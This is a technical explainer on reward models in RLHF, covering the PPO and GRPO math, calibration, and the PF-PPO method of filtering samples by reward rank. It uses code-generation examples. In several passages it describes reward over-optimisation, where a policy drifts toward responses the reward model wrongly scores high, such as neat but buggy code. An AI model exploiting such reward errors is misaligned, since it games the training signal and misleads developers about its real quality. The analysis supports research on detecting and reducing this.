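# Unreliable reward-model scores and the filtering of training samples in RLHF

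## How a reward model trains a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers to the same question, a second network, called the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will choose, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; web edition of November 2026) traces the method from control problems and Atari games to ChatGPT, whose release made it widely known.

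The second network, the reward model, gives each answer a single number, its reward. The reward is an estimate and is often wrong, especially on code and other tasks that take long reasoning to judge. Many researchers try to build better reward models. In *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) instead left the reward model unchanged and changed which answers the language model learns from. Their method, Policy Filtration for PPO (PF-PPO), selects answers to each prompt by the rank of their rewards. Whether such a filter can help depends on how rewards change the language model.

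### Three stages and one prompt

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three-stage method used to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which became the standard approach. A small programming task can illustrate all three stages: "Write a Python function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list."

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. A model that has only been pretrained on web text continues the text it is given, so it might follow this prompt with more exercises of the same kind. People therefore write good answers, and the model learns to predict them one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. About 13,000 prompts were enough for InstructGPT at this stage. The model now replies with a function, though not always a correct one. Written answers are expensive, and Liu, Shi and Sun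 (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

The second stage, reward modelling, relies on such comparisons. The fine-tuned model writes several answers to the same prompt, and labellers rank them. Ouyang and colleagues used 33,000 prompts and had labellers rank between four and nine answers to each. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The reward model starts as a copy of a fine-tuned language model, with a new final layer that outputs one number instead of a next token.

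In the third stage, reinforcement learning, the language model is called the "policy". It generates new responses to prompts without human labels (31,000 prompts for InstructGPT). The reward model scores each response, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. No person looks at these responses during training, so anything the policy learns at this stage about good and bad code comes from the reward model.

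Suppose the policy writes four responses to the example prompt. The rewards below are invented. The actual score is 1 if the code passes every test and 0 otherwise.

| Response | What the code does | Actual score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set, then sort | Removes duplicates, sorts, returns the second-last item | 1 | 1.2 |
| Plain sort | Sorts and returns the second-last item, so the list 5, 5, 3 gives 5 | 0 | 0.9 |
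| Two loops | Finds the largest number, then the largest one below it, in clumsy code | 1 | 0.2 |
| Crash | Calls a function that does not exist | 0 | −0.3 |

The reward model gets the first and last rows right, but it scores a neat function with a bug above a clumsy one that works.

### From comparisons to rewards

A comparison records which answer won and attaches no number to the win. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons, supplies the link. It makes the probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$, given prompt $x$, depend only on the gap between their rewards:

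$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The score gap between "set, then sort" and the crashing response is 1.2 − (−0.3) = 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the reward model predicts that about 82 in 100 labellers would choose the working function. The gap between "set, then sort" and the plain sort is only 0.3, and σ(0.3) is about 0.57, so the model predicts that only about 57 in 100 would choose "set, then sort".

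Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible. For each pair, with $y_c$ the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one, it minimises

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

If the labeller chose the working function over the crashing one, the loss is −log 0.82, or about 0.20. If the labeller had chosen the crashing one, the loss would be 1.70, and training would strongly reduce the gap between the two rewards. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is σ(gap) − 1, which is −0.18 for the pair with the wide gap and −0.43 for the pair with the narrow one, so most of the adjustment during training comes from pairs that the model has not yet separated.

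The formula depends only on the differences between rewards. Adding 10 to every reward for a prompt leaves each probability unchanged, so comparisons can identify only reward differences, as Liu and colleagues note. A reward of 0.9 therefore means little without the rewards for other responses to the same prompt. Ouyang and colleagues fixed the zero point by hand, shifting the rewards so that human-written demonstrations averaged 0.

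Disagreement among labellers also limits a reward model's accuracy. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Its reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose comparisons were in the training data 72% of the time, and those of other labellers 70% of the time. Much of that error comes from differences in taste. Whether a function passes its tests is an objective question, but the reward model has no access to the tests and learns about correctness from the same kind of comparison.

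### The objective and the policy gradient

A policy that simply maximised reward could drift towards odd responses on which the reward model happens to err upwards, a failure known as reward over-optimisation. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, normally the model that came out of supervised fine-tuning:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big(r(x,y)\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

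The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. The ratio $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is how many times as probable a response is under the policy as under the reference. If training has made "set, then sort" twenty times as probable, the logarithm is about 3.0. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.3, and a reward of 1.2 counts as 0.9. A larger β keeps the policy nearer its starting point, and a smaller one lets it move further to increase reward. The penalty applies equally to moves towards correct code and moves towards buggy code that scores well.

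To climb this objective, algorithms estimate a policy gradient, the direction in which to change the policy's parameters θ:

$$g = \mathbb{E}\big(A \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big)$$

The gradient term is the direction of parameter change that makes response $y$ more probable. The advantage, $A$, measures how far the response's reward is above or below the expected reward. Its sign and size determine whether the response becomes more or less likely, and how strongly. One simple estimate of the expected reward is the mean reward of several responses to the same prompt. In the example the mean is 0.5, so the advantages are +0.7, +0.4, −0.3 and −0.8 from the top of the table to the bottom.

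Subtracting such a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the response being scored. The probabilities of all possible responses sum to one, so the effects of subtracting the same amount from every reward cancel out on average. The baseline reduces the variance of the estimated gradient, which is how much the estimate scatters from one batch of samples to the next. It does not correct a wrong reward, so the plain sort, despite its bug, has a positive advantage and becomes more likely, while the correct two-loop function becomes less likely.

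### What PPO adds

Sampling responses from a large model is slow, and it is tempting to take several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, though, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the responses. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, dealt with this by tracking the ratio ρ of a token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that sampled it. Their algorithm, PPO, maximises

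$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big)$$

where the clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and ε is typically 0.2. Take a token with advantage +0.7. As its ratio rises from 1 to 1.2 the expression grows from 0.70 to 0.84. Beyond 1.2 it stays at 0.84, and that token no longer pushes the policy. For a token with advantage −0.8 the push stops once the ratio has fallen below 0.8. If the ratio has moved the wrong way, the minimum selects the unclipped term and the full gradient pulls it back.

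Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a KL penalty. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that clipping removes the incentive to push the probability ratio past the boundary, but updates made for other tokens can still carry it past. Clipping also doesn't check whether an advantage has the right sign, so a bug with a positive advantage is still reinforced until its probability has risen by 20%.

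PPO's other component is the critic, a value network that predicts how much reward is still to come at each token. The reward model scores only the finished response, and the critic spreads that score over the tokens. If its prediction falls from 0.6 to 0.1 when the code picks the second-last item without removing duplicates, the tokens at that point get an advantage of roughly −0.5, while harmless tokens before them get an advantage near zero. This is more detailed guidance than one number per response, but the critic learns from the same rewards. If the reward model keeps giving 0.9 to plain sorts, the critic will learn to predict 0.9 for them, and its prediction won't fall at the mistake. Ouyang and colleagues even initialized their critic with the reward model's weights.

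### How GRPO differs

A critic is usually about as large as the policy, which makes it expensive in memory and computation. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does without one. For each prompt the policy samples a group of responses, 64 in that work, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

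$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The standard deviation of the four example rewards is 0.59, so the advantages become +1.19, +0.68, −0.51 and −1.36. Every token in a response receives that response's advantage, so the faulty indexing in the plain sort gets as much credit as the function's name. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped ratio and moves the KL penalty from the reward to the loss.

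*OR Else* (2026) notes that because the group sets the scale, the quality of the estimate depends on the number of responses and on how much their rewards differ. If a group's rewards are 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49, the gaps may be only noise, but dividing by the group's standard deviation turns them into advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The highest and lowest advantages are slightly further from zero than those in the earlier example, where the rewards spanned 1.5. Because the responses share a mean, one badly wrong reward also shifts the advantage of every other response in the group.

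### Learned rewards beside verifiable ones

For some tasks a program can check the response directly, by running unit tests or comparing a final answer with the known one. Training on the result of such a check, called a verifiable reward, has become the main way to improve mathematics and coding. Reward models are still used alongside it. Lambert's 2026 edition lists preference training and training on verifiable rewards as separate parts of post-training, the first for style and for preferences that are hard to quantify. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose recipe others have followed, finished its training with a round that combined verifiable rewards for reasoning problems with preference reward models for general requests. Liu and colleagues call the two complementary, since a checker covers only what can be checked objectively and does not measure helpfulness, safety or tone. However,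 Lambert reports that many reasoning recipes switch off the KL penalty.

Zhang and colleagues chose code and mathematics because they could measure actual scores there and see where the rewards went wrong. But on these tasks, a developer can often train on the check itself instead of using a reward model. Filters are most needed on tasks that have no such check, which are also the tasks where it is hardest to measure how well a filter works.

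### The argument for filtering

Deleting the two middle rows of the table would leave one correct function to reinforce and one crash to discourage, both with the right sign. The example was built to produce this result. For real reward models, Zhang and colleagues' argument can be divided into four premises, each of which could fail while the others hold.

1. **Reliability varies across responses, and the reward itself reveals where.** Zhang and colleagues observed that high and low rewards tracked actual scores more closely than moderate ones. Both halves of the premise matter, because a filter that sees only rewards can do nothing about errors that fall evenly across them.

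2. **Unreliable rewards harm the update.** A reward with the wrong sign relative to its group pushes the policy the wrong way, as with the plain sort. But errors that point in no consistent direction may cancel over thousands of responses and cost only time.

3. **Dropping the unreliable rewards raises the signal-to-noise ratio.** This ratio is the squared expected useful part of an update divided by the variance around it. Filtering also leaves fewer responses to average over, which raises the variance, so the rewards that remain must be better by enough to make up for the loss.

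4. **A higher ratio yields a better policy.** It does if the useful part of the update points towards higher actual scores. If some of the highest rewards go to responses that merely look good to the reward model, a cleaner signal will take the policy to those responses sooner.

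## What it means for a reward to be reliable

Whether the first premise holds depends on what "reliable" means. *Policy Filtration in RLHF to Fine-Tune LLM for Code Generation* (Zhang and Shen, 2024), the first version of the PF-PPO paper, calls a reward model reliable where responses with similar rewards perform consistently. Other researchers ask whether the reward model ranks two responses correctly, whether its confidence is justified, whether it unfairly favours some kinds of response, or whether a retrained copy would give the same score. A reward model can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another.

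### Accuracy and calibration

Most benchmarks measure pairwise accuracy. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define it as the share of response pairs for which the difference in reward has the same sign as the difference in true quality. With $s$ for the actual score:

$$\mathrm{acc} = P\Big(\mathrm{sign}\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big) = \mathrm{sign}\big(s(x,y)-s(x,y')\big)\Big)$$

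If the score is pass or fail, two correct programs tie, and any small difference between their rewards would count as a mistake. The informative pairs have one passing and one failing response. The four functions in the earlier example form four such pairs. The reward model orders three of them correctly, so its accuracy is 75%. It gets the other one wrong because it puts the plain sort above the two loops.

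A reward model's accuracy depends on which pairs of responses it is tested on. Razin and colleagues point out that RLHF applies the reward model only to the current policy's own responses, while benchmarks usually contain responses from other sources, so benchmark accuracy may not reflect how well the model ranks the policy's responses. For example, a working function is easy to rank above one that crashes, but once the policy stops writing code that crashes, only harder pairs remain.

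Accuracy also ignores how far apart two rewards are. Calibration takes the distance into account. A reward model is calibrated if, over many pairs with a gap of 1.5, the higher-scored response is the better one 82% of the time, as the Bradley–Terry formula implies, and likewise for other gaps. The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, compute it by sorting predictions into bins according to their probability and averaging the mismatch:

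$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{freq}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\big|$$

Here $\mathrm{conf}_b$ is the average predicted probability in bin $b$, $\mathrm{freq}_b$ is the share of those predictions that came true, and $n_b$ is the number of predictions in the bin.

The table below shows the results of applying the four functions to three invented sets of rewards. Average confidence is the probability, implied by the rewards, that the higher-scored response is preferred, averaged over the four pairs.

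| Response | Actual score | Original rewards | Multiplied by ten | Squeezed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set, then sort | 1 | 1.2 | 12 | 0.04 |
| Two loops | 1 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.03 |
| Plain sort | 0 | 0.9 | 9 | 0.02 |
| Crash | 0 | −0.3 | −3 | 0.01 |
| **Pairwise accuracy** | | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| **Average confidence** | | 67% | 99% | just over 50% |

Four pairs are far too few to measure calibration, but suppose the same pattern held over thousands. Multiplying the rewards by ten changes no ranking, so accuracy stays at 75%, but the implied confidence that the buggy plain sort beats the working two-loop function rises from 67% to 99.9%. The squeezed rewards rank every working function above every broken one, but imply close to 50% confidence in each comparison. A reward model can also be well calibrated but inaccurate. If it gave every response the same score, it would imply 50% confidence in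 each comparison and be right half the time, so it would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling good responses from bad ones.

Training can be slow when the rewards for a policy's responses vary little. Razin and colleagues proved that the time a policy needs to improve by a given amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance of its rewards. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time becomes ten times longer. Rescaling can remove a difference in overall scale between two reward models, but it does not help when a model separates responses well in general and barely separates those of the policy being trained. A policy can therefore improve more slowly with a perfectly accurate reward model than with an inaccurate one. In a synthetic experiment in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) found only a weak positive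 correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy.

Some reward models have low calibration errors. *WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on real user conversations, reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 2.76% on RM-Bench Normal, a benchmark of paired responses. Its developers converted each reward gap into a confidence with the formula σ(a × gap + b), fitted a and b on half of the data and measured the error on the other half. The fit corrects the kind of overconfidence that would come from multiplying every reward by ten, so 2.76% is the error after correction. It cannot correct an error confined to moderate rewards, because it adjusts only two numbers.

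Thies and colleagues measured calibration on RewardBench 2, where each prompt comes with four candidate responses. They gave each response a probability of being the best, proportional to the exponential of its reward. The original rewards in the table would give "set, then sort" a probability of 43%. Reward models with low calibration error also tended to be accurate. This correlation was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and for instructions with precise constraints. Thies and colleagues suggest that confidence tracks correctness less well in the last two areas because a small slip can make the whole answer wrong. A small slip can also make code wrong when it must pass every test.

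### Spread, bias and uncertainty

Responses with the same reward can differ in actual quality. Suppose the actual score is the share of tests that a program passes, and fifty programs all have a reward near 0.5. If each program passes half of its tests, the actual scores have no spread. If 25 programs pass every test and 25 pass none, the average actual score is still 0.5, but the spread is as large as possible.

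With pass/fail scoring, the variance of the rewards depends only on the pass rate $p$. It equals $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when half the programs pass and 0.0475 when 95% do. Zhang and Shen's criterion of consistent performance at similar rewards is then equivalent to a pass rate near 0 or 1.

Systematic bias is an error that recurs for a recognisable kind of response, such as neat code with a bug. *CHARM* (2025) found a bias that depends on which language model wrote the response. It scored responses from 24 language models with the reward model Skywork-RM and used the scores to calculate how often each language model would beat each of the others. It then compared these win rates with the ones implied by the models' Elo ratings, which come from human votes on Chatbot Arena. The reward model over-valued the responses of certain language models. A correction fitted on only two language models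 also reduced the mismatch for others, which suggests that the over-valued responses share some feature.

A biased reward can also be confident. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example about American presidential elections. In the better response, the assistant admits it doesn't know the answer and suggests Google. In the worse one, it claims to have searched and gives a fluent but subtly inaccurate explanation. Their reward models strongly favoured the worse response. The researchers had written that response by hand, so it probably differed from the model-written text that the reward models had learned from. One such pair among thousands would hardly change the average calibration error.

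A reward score is uncertain to the extent that it depends on chance in training. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward heads (final layers that each output a reward) on the same set of about 50,000 preference pairs. On each of four benchmark sets, the ten rewards for a single response had an average variance above 4, or a standard deviation of roughly 2. Raising one response's reward by 2 is enough to move the predicted preference for it from 50% to 88%. The heads also disagreed about the difference in reward between preferred and rejected responses, so their scores did not differ only by a constant.

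However, all ten heads sat on one frozen language model and could share any mistake that came from it, so their agreement would not prove that a reward was correct. An ordinary reward model gives no estimate of uncertainty, as Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) note in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*.

### The plots behind PF-PPO

Zhang and Shen based their method on an experiment with HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 hand-written Python problems with tests. A fine-tuned policy wrote 10 responses to each problem, and a reward model trained in the usual way scored them. Zhang and Shen grouped responses with similar rewards and plotted each group's average correctness against its reward as a line. They repeated this with different sets of responses to get ten lines.

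The lines ran close together at high rewards (for instance, above 0.8 on a scale that ends at 1) and at low rewards, but scattered at moderate ones. The 2025 version of the paper shows the same pattern in plots for MBPP (short Python problems), LeetCode contest problems, and Ape210K and CMATH, two collections of Chinese school mathematics. Zhang and colleagues use this pattern as evidence for the first premise and as their reason for having PF-PPO favour the highest- and lowest-ranked responses. They then choose among filters using R-squared, which measures how well a straight line fits such grouped points.

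Five datasets make it unlikely that the pattern is a quirk of HumanEval. They do not settle what causes the scatter.

### Why a calibrated reward model would scatter too

Zhang and colleagues do not report group sizes or error bands for the lines. The following calculation is not theirs and assumes a group size.

Imagine a reward model with perfect calibration, so that each reward stands for a definite pass rate $p$ and responses with that reward pass exactly that often in the long run. A group of $n$ independently sampled responses will still miss $p$ by chance. The standard deviation of its average is

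$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 50 responses, the standard error of the pass rate is about 0.07 at a pass rate of 0.5 and 0.03 at 0.05 or 0.95. Among ten lines, the highest and lowest would typically be about 22 percentage points apart near a pass rate of 0.5 and less than 10 apart near 0.05 or 0.95. A perfectly calibrated reward model would produce the pattern that Zhang and Shen observed.

Unequal group sizes could exaggerate the difference in standard deviation. If only 20 responses had moderate rewards and 400 had high ones, the standard deviation would be 0.11 for the moderate group and 0.01 for the high group, a tenfold difference.

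Scatter of this kind can't reveal errors in the reward model. Zhang and Shen describe repeating the experiment with new responses, not with new reward models. If the problems, the policy and the reward model stayed the same, the ten lines all estimate the same pass rate at each reward, and with enough responses they would merge, however good or bad the reward model was. Agreement between the lines is no evidence that the reward model is correct either. If a reward model gave 0.9 only to one kind of program, which always failed, all ten lines would show a pass rate of zero at 0.9.

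The information about the reward model is in the height of the lines. If 95% of responses pass at high rewards, a high reward is strong evidence that a program works, though one in twenty still fails. The appendix to the 2025 version includes an incorrect program with a high reward and a correct one with a low reward. If about half pass at moderate rewards, a moderate reward is weak evidence of whether a program works, and so of whether to encourage the response. This gives some support to a filter, but it doesn't show that the reward model made a mistake, because a moderate reward is the right one for a response that has an even chance of passing.

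The plots also pool responses to all problems, whereas PF-PPO ranks responses to the same problem. Comparisons determine only the differences between rewards for the same prompt, so a very good answer to one request might score 1 while a mediocre answer to another scores 100, an example from *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024).

Suppose that on one problem every correct program gets a reward of 0.3 and every incorrect one gets −0.2, while on a second problem correct programs get 0.9 and incorrect ones get 0.3. The reward model ranks the responses to each problem perfectly. But in a plot that pools both problems, the responses at 0.3 include correct programs from the first and incorrect programs from the second. If the two are equally common, the pass rate at 0.3 is 50%, and rewards of 0.3 look uninformative.

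Bai and colleagues report that their dialogue reward models became less calibrated at higher scores, which they attribute to a lack of comparisons between very good responses. Their result concerns how well reward gaps predict human preferences, so it need not contradict the plots. A high reward could be good evidence that a program works even if reward gaps are poor evidence about which of two high-scoring responses is better.

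### Measuring error instead of scatter

Forecasters meet the same difficulty when they check whether it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. They compare the observed frequencies with those a perfect forecast could produce by chance. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) describes a consistency band, the range that contains 90% of the curves a calibrated forecast would produce. Points outside the band suggest that the forecast is miscalibrated. *Why do some probabilistic forecasts lack reliability?* (2019) illustrates this with artificial forecasts built to be perfectly reliable, whose observed frequencies all fell within 99% consistency bars.

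A similar test could separate genuine uncertainty from error in the middle of the reward range. It would use pairs of responses to the same problem, one passing and one failing, both with moderate rewards. Fitting a and b on other problems, as *WildReward* did on other pairs, would turn each reward gap into a probability that the higher-scored response passes.

A reward model can be tested on pairs of programs, one from each of 400 problems, for which the reward gap implies a 57% probability that the higher-scored program is better. If the model is calibrated, the observed share of pairs in which it is better should fall between about 53% and 62% in 95 of 100 such tests. A result of 57% would mean that the model can barely tell the programs apart and that the small gap between their rewards correctly reflects this. If the result were 45%, the worse program would be getting the higher reward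 more often than not. HumanEval is rather small for this test, since using one pair from each of its 164 problems would widen the range to between 50% and 65%.

Running the same test at high and low rewards would show whether calibration is worse in the middle. The argument for filtering depends on this difference if moderate rewards are to count as wrong and not merely weak. Even then, opposite biases could cancel in the average, since neat programs with bugs might pass less often than their rewards imply, and clumsy working ones more often. Sorting the pairs by features such as length or type of bug would reveal these biases. PF-PPO uses only the rank of the reward, so it would tend to discard the neat, broken programs if they ranked in the middle and train the policy towards them if they ranked at the top.

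## Why code and long reasoning are hard to score

In PF-PPO's experiments, a neat program with a bug received a high reward. Zhang and colleagues print it in an appendix with three other responses to the same prompt. The task is to write a Python function that converts a fraction to a decimal string and puts any repeating digits in parentheses, so that 1/3 becomes "0.(3)" and 1/6 becomes "0.1(6)".

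### Four programs for one problem

All four programs do long division. They multiply the remainder by ten, divide to get the next digit, and record the position at which each remainder first appears. When a remainder appears again, the digits since its first appearance repeat forever. The outputs below come from tracing the printed code by hand, and the names are invented.

| Program | Reward | 2/1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
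|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | High | 2 | 0.5 | 0.(3) | 0.1(6) |
| Compact | Low | 2 | 0.5 | 0.(3) | 0.1(6) |
| Early bracket | High | 2 | 0.5 | **0(.3)** | **0.(16)** |
| Missing case | Low | 2 | **crashes** | 0.(3) | 0.1(6) |

The early-bracket program stores the decimal point at index 0 of its character list but counts only digits when it records a remainder's position, so each recorded position is one too low. For 1/3, it records position 0 for the first remainder, 1. Dividing 10 by 3 gives the digit 3 and the remainder 1 again, so the program inserts "(" at position 0, in front of the point, and adds ")" at the end, producing "0(.3)". For 1/6, the same error produces "0.(16)", which has the right format but is a different number.

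The early-bracket program stores the point in the list, as the clear program does, but fails to add 1 to the index to account for it. The compact program doesn't need to add 1 because it leaves the point out of the list. Each line of the early-bracket program would be correct in some working solution, so a reader has to track the list's contents to notice the bug. The explanation under the code even puts the parenthesis in the right place, immediately before the repeating part. Zhang and colleagues say that GPT-4 could hardly find the mistake either.

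The compact program is correct, as labelled. For 2/1, the remainder is 0, so the program returns "2" before it reaches the code for decimals. Zhang and colleagues attribute its low reward to poor readability, because it packs several operations into one line. That is plausible, but its introductory explanation is also much shorter than the clear program's, and one pair of responses cannot show which of these differences in presentation lowered the reward.

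The early-bracket program, which got the high reward, fails on every repeating decimal, so it gets only 14 of the 99 fractions from 1/2 to 1/100 right. The missing-case program, which got the low reward, crashes on every decimal that ends but gets the other 85 right. If the actual score is pass or fail, both score 0 and should rank equally. If it is the share of tests passed, the right order depends on which fractions the tests contain. Zhang and colleagues found that their reward model was less accurate on LeetCode contest problems, where PF-PPO gained most, and especially when both responses contained errors.

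In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) studied 45 existing reward models and found that most could not tell degrees of correctness in code apart. One of their test sets for this pairs programs that pass many tests with versions that pass more or all of them. The set has only 37 pairs, though, so a reward model that guessed at random could easily score 58%.

Running the code once on 1/3 would expose the early bracket. An ordinary reward model only reads the code and has to predict what it would do. *BigCodeReward*, a test built from 4,700 human votes in *BigCodeArena* (2025), found that reward models were generally more accurate when they were also given the code's output. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends execution as the main reward wherever tests exist, with learned preferences for secondary goals.

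### One error in a long answer

A longer proof or program has more steps that can be wrong. If each step is right with probability 0.98, independently of the others, a ten-step answer is entirely right 82% of the time and a fifty-step answer only 36% of the time. But a wrong fifty-step answer contains, on average, fewer than two wrong steps, so a reward model that responds to the general quality of the text will penalize it only slightly.

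In practice, errors are not independent, because later steps build on earlier ones. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) therefore defines correctness for a prefix, meaning the question and all steps so far. If a step is false or does not follow from the earlier ones, every prefix that includes it counts as wrong, even if the remaining algebra is correct.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) shows that a model can get many steps right and still rarely produce a fully correct solution. Human annotators graded 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to difficult mathematics problems and judged 58% of the steps correct. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were entirely correct. Errors tended to appear in the middle of a solution, after several sound steps. A reward model that averaged over steps would give many of the failed solutions a moderate score, and a promising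 start could raise that score further.

### Training data and a changing policy

A reward model might learn to catch such errors from enough examples. The PF-PPO team used 7,000 prompts for their general code reward model and only 400 for LeetCode. They sampled five responses to each prompt from the policy and kept the two whose text differed most. This gave one comparison per prompt, far fewer in total than InstructGPT's reward model was trained on.

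Choosing the most different pair also makes the comparison harder to interpret. When two programs differ in dozens of places, the comparison does not show which difference decided the outcome. The early-bracket program and its corrected version differ only by a "+1", so this selection rule would rarely pair two such programs.

*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) measured how the amount of training data affects reward models for agents that fix reported problems in real software. The reward model reads a trajectory (the full record of an agent's actions and its tools' replies) and the final code change, then estimates the probability that the change solves the problem. With 500 training trajectories, its expected calibration error was 0.481, about seven times the error with 100,000. Reward models trained on fewer than 5,000 trajectories could do worse when they had more attempts to choose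 from, because a single failed attempt with an extremely high score could be selected over the rest. These thresholds may not apply to PF-PPO's much shorter programs, but 400 comparisons is very few by these standards.

The policy also changes during training, so its responses may stop resembling those the reward model learned from. There is little evidence here that this greatly reduces accuracy. Shum and colleagues compared reward models by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful trajectory scores above a randomly chosen failed one. Reward models trained on trajectories from the policy they were tested on had an AUC of 0.785 for one policy and 0.727 for another. Training on Claude Sonnet 4's trajectories gave 0.778 and 0.728. Training on a mixture gave 0.804 and 0.751, so varied data helped more than data matched to the policy.

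PF-PPO's figures do not show steady decay either. R-squared on grouped responses was 0.886 before reinforcement learning, 0.907 midway and 0.876 at the end. However, grouping can hide errors on individual responses, and training made only five passes over the prompts. A longer run could take the policy further from familiar code.

### Equally good at choosing, unequal in training

Shum and colleagues compared two early reward models, A and B. They had an agent make several attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked software problems, and submitted the attempt that the reward model scored highest. Using A raised the share of solved tasks by 4.7 percentage points, and using B raised it by 4.5. But when they used the models' scores as rewards for reinforcement learning, performance improved smoothly with A, while training with B became unstable and collapsed.

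Picking the best attempt depends only on which response has the top score, but reinforcement learning also uses the scores of all the others. The two reward models differed across all the scores, with A's AUC 0.095 higher than B's and its expected calibration error about a third as large. B often gave low scores to successful attempts and high scores to failed ones.

Shum and colleagues conclude that a reward model used for training needs good classification and calibration as well as the ability to pick the best attempt. Their experiment does not show which of the two mattered more. Both reward models were trained on 20,000 trajectories, but A's data had two successful trajectories for every failed one and came from several policies and data sources, while B's had one successful trajectory for every four failed and came from a single source and a different policy. The AUC also pools attempts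 at all 500 tasks, so some of A's lead on that measure could come from recognising easy tasks.

They also argue mathematically that a calibrated reward gives the same expected update as the true pass/fail labels, but this is not always true. For example, a constant reward equal to the success rate is calibrated but produces an expected update of zero, whereas the true labels would push the policy towards success.

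The final reward model, SWE-RM, was trained on about 100,000 trajectories. Using it to pick the best of 32 attempts raised Qwen3-Coder-Max's score on SWE-bench Verified from 67.0% to 74.6%. Its AUC for that policy was 0.768, so it ranked the failed attempt above the successful one in almost a quarter of success–failure pairs. In reinforcement learning, the trained policy reached 54.8% when SWE-RM's score was added to the test result, compared with 51.8% with test results alone. Using SWE-RM's score alone gave faster early progress but weaker results later. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on four other benchmarks.

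| Reward used in training | SWE-Bench Live (Lite) | SWE-Bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-Bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests plus SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated reward model | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The poorly calibrated reward model is separate from A and B. It was trained on 5,000 trajectories and also had a lower AUC, so the last row shows how much a bad reward model hurts results but does not isolate the effect of poor calibration. The second and third rows are nearly equal, which is encouraging for tasks without tests, although SWE-RM itself was trained on test results.

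### Accuracy by domain

Current reward models score short, self-contained code more accurately than PF-PPO's motivation might suggest. Paul and colleagues compiled about 8,900 pairs of programs in eight languages, with separate sets for correctness, speed, memory use, readability and security. Athene-RM-70B, a general-purpose reward model, picked the correct program 87.7% of the time, and the much smaller Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B did so 87.3% of the time. On speed, their accuracy fell to 67.1% and 64.6%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

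The correctness figures somewhat overstate the reward models' ability. Many pairs come from programming contests, often with one buggy and one repaired version, and most reward models did substantially worse on changes taken from real software projects. Paul and colleagues' own 32-billion-parameter model reached 94.3% on correctness and 85.0% on speed after training on more than 350,000 code comparisons. Some of those comparisons came from the same kind of project history as the test, though from different projects and earlier dates. The model's lead suggests that much of the other models' weakness on code comes from a lack of suitable training data.

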